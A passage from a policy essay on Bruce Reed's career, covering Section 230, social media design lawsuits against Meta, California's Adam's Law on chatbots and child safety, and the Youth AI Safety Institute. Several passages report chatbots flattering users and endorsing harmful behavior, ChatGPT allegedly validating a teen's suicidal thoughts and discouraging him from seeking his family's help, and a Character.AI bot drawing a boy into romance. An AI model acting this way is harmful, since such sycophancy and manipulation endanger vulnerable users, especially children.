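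Conditional immunity could fail in such a case. Citron and Wittes's wording concerns *unlawful* uses, and a video of a foolish stunt is usually lawful. A company that worked hard against crime on its service might therefore keep its immunity while recommending the challenge to children. A promotion rule would apply directly to the company and place little burden on a small forum that lists posts by date. It fits this harm better than the essay's other proposals, though a company could still raise a First Amendment defense.

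### Lawsuits over design

Since 2020 plaintiffs have made more headway in court than reformers have in Congress, mainly by suing over how platforms work instead of what users post. Such claims may avoid Section 230, as Public Knowledge's *A Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation, Part III* explains. Families, school districts and states have therefore challenged features such as infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so users never reach the end of a page.

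Two juries ruled against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on consecutive days in March 2026, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. One decided a case that New Mexico brought, in which Meta's total bill later reached $942 million. The other, in Los Angeles, heard the case of a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health.

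The Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social* (2026). Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". However, the jury did not have to find a single cause or decide how social media affects teenagers in general, so its verdict adds little to the research on the wider population.

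Meta then asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that Kaley was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. This is the best argument against design claims, since few people would spend hours on the platforms without that content. The plaintiffs' best reply is that the same videos would be less compelling if the feed ended or stopped selecting the next one automatically. The judge let the verdict stand, and Meta appealed in July.

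Most of the later cases ended in settlements:

| Case | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Breathitt County School District, Kentucky | Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube paid $27 million in May, before trial |
| States against Meta, in federal court in Oakland | Meta agreed in August, during the trial, to pay up to $17.1 billion and change its products |
| Two young people in Los Angeles | Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled; Snap followed on 2 November, after jury selection had begun |

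Bansal (2026), in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, described the Oakland trial as the first from a group of more than 3,000 federal cases to reach a jury. Four states were trying claims under their own consumer protection laws, and 29 accused Meta of illegally collecting children's data. Meta said it could face up to $1.4 trillion in damages. It settled before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could testify. Reports differ on which states share the money. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B in landmark child safety* (2026) counts 47 states, while Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* counts the 29 in the lawsuit.

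*Meta to pay $17 billion* (Lecher, 2026) reports that under the deal, Meta will limit "likes" and time on its platforms for teenagers. These limits come much closer to moderating the business model than anything Congress has passed. But a settlement binds only the company that signs it and leaves the legal question open. If the appeals courts accept Meta's argument about Kaley, other companies will have far less reason to settle.

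### Recommendations, appeals and bills in Congress

On 10 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also made Section 230 less useful to companies by ruling that it is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Meta and TikTok therefore could not immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to dismiss the claims against them, and more than 3,000 lawsuits could go ahead.

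Masnick objected in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that early dismissal of lawsuits is the law's main benefit. Without it, he argued, websites will delete lawful posts to avoid the expense of a case they would win. He quoted an earlier opinion in which the same court warned of "death by ten thousand duck-bites". The statute also provides that "no cause of action may be brought", which reads like a bar on suing. But Masnick overstates the change, because a trial judge can still dismiss a case early under Section 230. Companies have lost only the right to appeal immediately when the judge refuses.

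Courts are also divided over whether recommendations count as speech. California requires a parent's consent before a platform shows a child a personalized feed, and in August a federal court in San Jose declined to block the law. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what users will find interesting are not protected speech. Law professors, including the dean of Berkeley's law school, argued the opposite to the Ninth Circuit in September, saying that the First Amendment protects decisions about which messages belong together, according to MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026).

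If a recommendation is a platform's own speech, the First Amendment may protect it, but Section 230 may not, because Section 230 covers only information from someone else. The Philadelphia court used this reasoning against TikTok. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) argues that platforms should have immunity for recommendations too. Meta raised both the First Amendment and Section 230 as defenses in August when it asked the Supreme Court to stop a similar lawsuit by Nevada.

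Congress has focused on regulating platforms directly. The House passed a package of children's online safety bills at the end of June, but the Senate had a competing measure. According to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), the proposals differ over a "duty of care", a legal obligation to protect young users from harm. Joe Mullin, in *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online* (2026), warned that the House package would push companies to check every user's age, including adults'.

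Other bills would change Section 230 itself. Democracy Journal's *Bipartisanship Reinvigorated* counts dozens of them, ranging from narrower rules to complete repeal after a set date. Some would remove the immunity for advertisements or recommended content, which is close to what Reed and Steyer proposed. Opponents of repeal, including some of the platforms' critics, were still campaigning against it in November 2026. Public Knowledge's *Repealing Section 230 Won't Protect Kids Online* accepts that companies have designed products that predictably expose children to harm, but argues that repeal would disrupt moderation and leave the most dangerous design choices largely alone.

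## What carried over to AI policy

Reed went from Common Sense to the Biden White House, where OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 soon made AI a large part of his job. Since then, as in his earlier work, he has wanted government to act early, bargained with companies, treated California as a route to national rules, and wanted companies to be held accountable for harm. But many other people held the same views, and some had far more power than Reed to act on them.

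### Acting early

In May 2026 Hendrix asked Reed whether the country had already repeated its social media mistakes with AI. Reed answered that it was "in the process of making the same mistake" but still had time. He said Washington was "largely absent" and that pressure from the industry and sometimes from the Trump administration made even state legislation difficult.

Reed also has a political reason for moving early that does not depend on social media. He told Sidecar that officials cooperate more easily on a new problem because they have not yet worked out "what turf they're trying to protect".

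Reed argues for urgency mostly by citing how many children use chatbots. He wrote that nearly three-quarters of American teenagers had used AI companions, chatbots that serve as friends or romantic partners, and that more than half used them regularly. Minnesota's attorney general gave lower figures, saying that about half of teenagers used them and 24 percent did so at least weekly. The surveys may define companions and regular use differently. Reed has also overstated one finding. Hendrix described it as nearly a third of children finding these conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends, but on the Sidecar podcast Reed said a third would "rather talk to a chatbot".

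Research on flattery provides better evidence of a danger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis written for California legislators, describes a study in which chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than people did. After one exchange with a flattering chatbot, participants were less willing to resolve a quarrel and more certain they were right. They also trusted such chatbots more, which gives companies a reason to keep the flattery. The study does not show how many children suffer lasting harm.

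Anyone who acts early has to act on incomplete evidence. California lost its video game case partly because it could not prove that the games harmed children, so a law that restricts what chatbots tell minors could face the same objection.

The lesson of social media also probably doesn't explain what the White House did in 2023. Reed told Sidecar that some officials had worried about AI before ChatGPT, mainly for national security reasons, but that "most of us didn't see it coming". Biden's concern was deepfakes, fabricated audio or video of real people. Child safety advocates, including Steyer, also often compare AI with social media, so Reed may not have drawn the comparison from his own experience.

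### The commitments and executive order of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models before release. Reed told Sidecar that the companies were eager to agree because they needed the public to trust their products. He said they could not legally conspire to set common practices, so the White House became "the table they could gather around".

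Biden signed an executive order on AI that October. Reed said that an order cannot exceed the president's legal authority, and that its most important contents were therefore the commitments the companies had already made. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, so Reed overstated the case when he told Hendrix that the administration's guardrails on the most advanced models were all voluntary.

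When Reed dealt with Apple in 2018, tech companies faced the threat of a ballot measure. In 2023 they faced no comparable threat, so they could choose what to promise. The 2023 results were also easier to undo. President Trump revoked the executive order on AI in January 2025, although Reed says much of its content remains in effect.

Reed was one of several people behind the order. Landers and Barr reported in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (2023) that Obama met AI executives, pressed them on national security and discrimination, and discussed regulation with the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Biden saw a demonstration of ChatGPT that April, along with fake videos of himself, and later told his cabinet to draft recommendations. A White House official said he was involved "at every turn". These accounts come from the two presidents' aides, who had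 reason to credit their bosses, but the accounts still make it hard to treat the order as Reed's method applied to a new industry.

### A ballot measure with OpenAI

The closest parallel to 2018 came after Reed returned to Common Sense. In 2025 the group sponsored AB 1064, a California bill that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or other listed behavior. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Newsom vetoed it that October, saying it might amount to a ban on minors using the products at all.

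Common Sense and OpenAI then prepared rival ballot initiatives. OpenAI's mostly restated existing law, while Common Sense's contained new bans, according to CalMatters (2026). On 9 January 2026 the two merged their proposals into one constitutional amendment, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls, undergo independent safety audits and stop their chatbots from simulating romance with minors. Common Sense Media (2026) said that it had written the measure and that OpenAI gave "full support". Steyer spoke for the group, and Reed's part in the deal is unclear.

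Critics mainly objected that the measure would protect OpenAI from lawsuits by the families of children its product had harmed. The state's attorney general would have enforced it. According to a news report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the merger dropped a clause from Common Sense's version that would have let parents and children sue. In March, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw. EPIC (2026) said the measure limited families' ability to sue and noted that at least seven families had already sued the company over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations.

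EPIC's statement does not make clear whether the measure would have blocked lawsuits under existing law or only failed to create a new right to sue. Blocking lawsuits would have protected OpenAI, but without a new right to sue, families could still have sued for negligence or a defective product, as they were already doing. Either way, Common Sense had given up something it wanted in return for the support of a company that faced such lawsuits.

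Critics also disliked the use of a ballot measure. One told LAist that later changes would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature, which would make it hard to respond to new dangers. Children Now, Steyer's earlier group, wrote that the initiative had "numerous loopholes, partial protections, and serious limitations" on enforcement.

The measure never reached the ballot. Its sponsors, who had said they might withdraw it if legislators acted, halted the campaign. On 26 March Common Sense endorsed new legislation that built on the initiative's framework, by Senator Steve Padilla and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks.

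### The law that replaced it

Newsom signed the resulting bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. The legislature named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. His family alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking their help.

Most of the law's duties begin in July 2027. Companies must establish users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, a child's account will have no memory of earlier conversations and will be limited to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child or flattering the child excessively, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

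Families can sue under the law, but only over some violations. The California Senate's *A Victory for Children* lists these as failures in crisis referrals, notice to parents, default settings and the prevention of harmful output. Suppose a chatbot tells a 14-year-old that nobody else understands her, and its operator also sells her personal data. If the conversations harmed her and the operator had not taken reasonable measures to prevent them, her parents could sue. Selling her data would also break the law, but according to the Senate's description, only a public prosecutor could act on it.

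The two California bargains thus changed the right to sue in opposite directions:

| | Privacy, 2018 | Chatbots, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative's sponsors | Mactaggart, opposed by technology companies | Common Sense and OpenAI |
| Lawsuits under the initiative | Allowed for nearly any violation | Enforcement by the attorney general |
| Lawsuits under the final law | Data breaches only | Four kinds of violation |
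| Final vote | Unanimous | 39–0 in the Senate, 64–4 in the Assembly |

In 2018 companies accepted a milder law under the threat of a strict initiative. In 2026 OpenAI had already agreed to a joint initiative with Common Sense, and legislators then gave families more than it offered. Common Sense could argue that the initiative got OpenAI to accept audits and age checks, which made the later bill easier to pass. But OpenAI may have accepted them for its own reasons, and public criticism of the initiative also pushed legislators toward a stronger bill.

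Companies kept negotiating until the end. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reported tense talks between the bill's authors and OpenAI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also involved. Over the summer, the bill became weaker in some ways and stricter in others. A June version required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm. The final law requires action only for a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, and a company may connect the child directly to a crisis line instead of notifying the parent. But it added bans on simulated romance and on claims to a special understanding of the child.

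Forlini wrote that Anthropic had negotiated its way out of the bill because it does not admit users under 18. The exemption is narrower than that suggests, because a company that excludes minors must still check ages and publish how it does so (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

OpenAI's support may not have resulted from anyone's bargaining. A privacy lawyer quoted in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Hutchinson, 2026) said that companies that pay for safety controls generally want their competitors to face the same requirements. Apple may have had a similar motive in 2018, since it depended less on advertising than Google or Facebook did.

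### California and the fight over state AI laws

Reed still cites the 2018 privacy law as proof that California can set a standard for the country. He told Hendrix that Common Sense had since helped pass two more California laws. One is on transparency from developers of the most advanced models. The other makes devices send apps a signal of the user's age, and Adam's Law relies on that signal.

The companies have again responded to state laws mainly by seeking federal preemption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, had written that the company supported the goal of a single national approach. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave tens of millions of dollars to a political group that opposed state AI laws, according to Forlini.

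That December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Reed's point about executive orders applies too. A president cannot cancel a state law by order alone. The administration needs either a court to find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or Congress to pass a new statute.

By September 2026 OpenAI was praising Adam's Law. Its vice president Ann O'Leary wrote that the law would "set the standard for AI youth safety moving forward". This looks like the pattern Reed describes, in which companies accept California's rules and then prefer them to a patchwork. But OpenAI changed its position after the federal ban failed, so it may simply have concluded that it could not avoid state laws.

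After California's privacy law passed, Microsoft chose to extend the law's main rights to customers elsewhere. Chatbot rules are also spreading through other states' legislatures, which are writing their own laws. New York's legislature passed a bill that built on the language of AB 1064, a California bill that the governor had vetoed. Colorado requires companies to estimate the ages of people who use publicly available conversational AI, and Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods to satisfy both Colorado and California. Such laws would give people in those states rights that a company could not withdraw by changing its policy.

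Reed wrote in May that the Senate Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a bipartisan bill to protect minors from harmful AI companions. Such a law could help or hurt Californians, depending on whether it lets states pass stricter laws of their own. Steyer and the companies disagreed over the same question in 2019.

### Why Section 230 may not protect a chatbot

Section 230 protects companies from liability only for content that other people post, but a chatbot generates its own answers. The statute treats a company as a provider of any information it is even partly responsible for creating. Cox and Wyden, who wrote the law, have said that it does not cover text generated by AI.

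The builder falsely accused of stealing from customers could face the same accusation from a chatbot. If the chatbot invents the theft, no other person supplied the accusation, so its developer would have little basis for claiming immunity. If it instead quotes an accusation from a review site word for word, the developer has a much better argument. Summaries are harder to classify, because the chatbot chooses the words but takes the claim from someone else.

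Companies can also argue that a chatbot only recombines what its users and other writers supplied. Courts have not settled the question, but the argument is weak when the harm comes from a long conversation in which the chatbot encourages a particular child. Congress would not have to repeal Section 230 to let that child's family sue, so Reed and Steyer's polluter-pays rule is much less necessary in such cases.

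The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. After 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide, his mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbot had drawn him into a romantic relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected a request to dismiss the case on free speech grounds and let it proceed as a product liability claim. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the free speech question.

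The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that a chatbot's output differs from a human message because no programmer decides what it will be. It cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media that free speech protection may weaken as software makes more of the choices. But she wrote only for herself, and the majority generally treated platforms' choices about content as protected. A developer that carefully shapes its chatbot's views could also argue that the output expresses the developer's own ideas, and users may have a right to receive information from a chatbot.

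Adam's Law faces some legal risk. Its duty to take reasonable measures resembles the conditional immunity that Citron, Reed and Steyer favored, but the law creates liability directly instead of removing immunity. Some of the output it covers, such as excessive praise, is lawful when one person says it to another, so a rule against flattery may be harder to defend than a limit on how long a child can use the product.

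Reed has said less about lawsuits over AI than he and Steyer said about lawsuits over social media. He has praised state attorneys general for "holding the industry accountable" and said companies must answer for bad products. But the federal measures he worked on created no new right to sue, and most of his recent work has been on testing.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense opened its Youth AI Safety Institute on 5 May 2026, with Reed in charge and an annual budget of $20 million. Governments had set up about a dozen AI safety institutes by then, but Reed said they focused on national security and catastrophic risks and neglected immediate harm to children.

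The institute plans to set standards for what is safe and suitable at different ages, test products against them and publish the results for parents. Reed wants its ratings to start a "race to the top" like the one crash tests started among carmakers. He described the institute's work as "evaluation, not regulation" and said it would leave lobbying to the rest of Common Sense.

Testing a chatbot is harder than crash-testing a car because two cars of the same model behave almost identically in a crash, while a chatbot's answers vary with the conversation and its developer may update it soon after the test. A rating could quickly become outdated, or miss a danger that appears only after weeks of conversation. When Hendrix raised this problem, Reed agreed that the technical challenge was large but thought that agreeing on standards would be harder. Common Sense has set standards for films and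 games for two decades, but unlike chatbots, films and games do not change after they are reviewed.

The institute's backers include the Walton Family Foundation, companies whose products it will test, such as Anthropic, and affiliates of such companies, such as the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's position is especially awkward because it has also been a business partner of Common Sense and backed the ballot measure with it. Reed replied that Common Sense had spent 20 years earning its independence and that companies "yell" at it about their ratings. He also noted that the funding mixes philanthropic and company money, but he didn't give the companies' share. He said government testing would be "great" but that the present administration was not in the mood for it.

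His assurance that funders have no say in tests or results addresses direct interference, but staff might still go easier on a company whose grant is due for renewal, or choose standards that its products can already meet. The institute could address that concern by publishing its methods in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests and disclosing how much each company pays.

The standards may also gain legal weight. Under Adam's Law, a company must assess the risks of a new chatbot before releasing it in California, cite the public benchmarks it consulted and describe any child safety organization that helped it develop new tests. The law does not mention the institute, but a company could use the institute's benchmarks as part of its evidence that it had assessed those risks properly. If the benchmarks were too lenient, they would mislead regulators as well as parents.

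This emphasis on testing has no clear counterpart in the 2020 essay, whose remedies all concerned a company's liability for content already online. Closer precedents are Common Sense's ratings, which began long before Reed joined, and the 2023 commitments. By Reed's own account, his time in the White House shaped this part of his approach. He told Hendrix that in government he had seen AI executives accept that it "made a lot of sense to test their products" before selling them.
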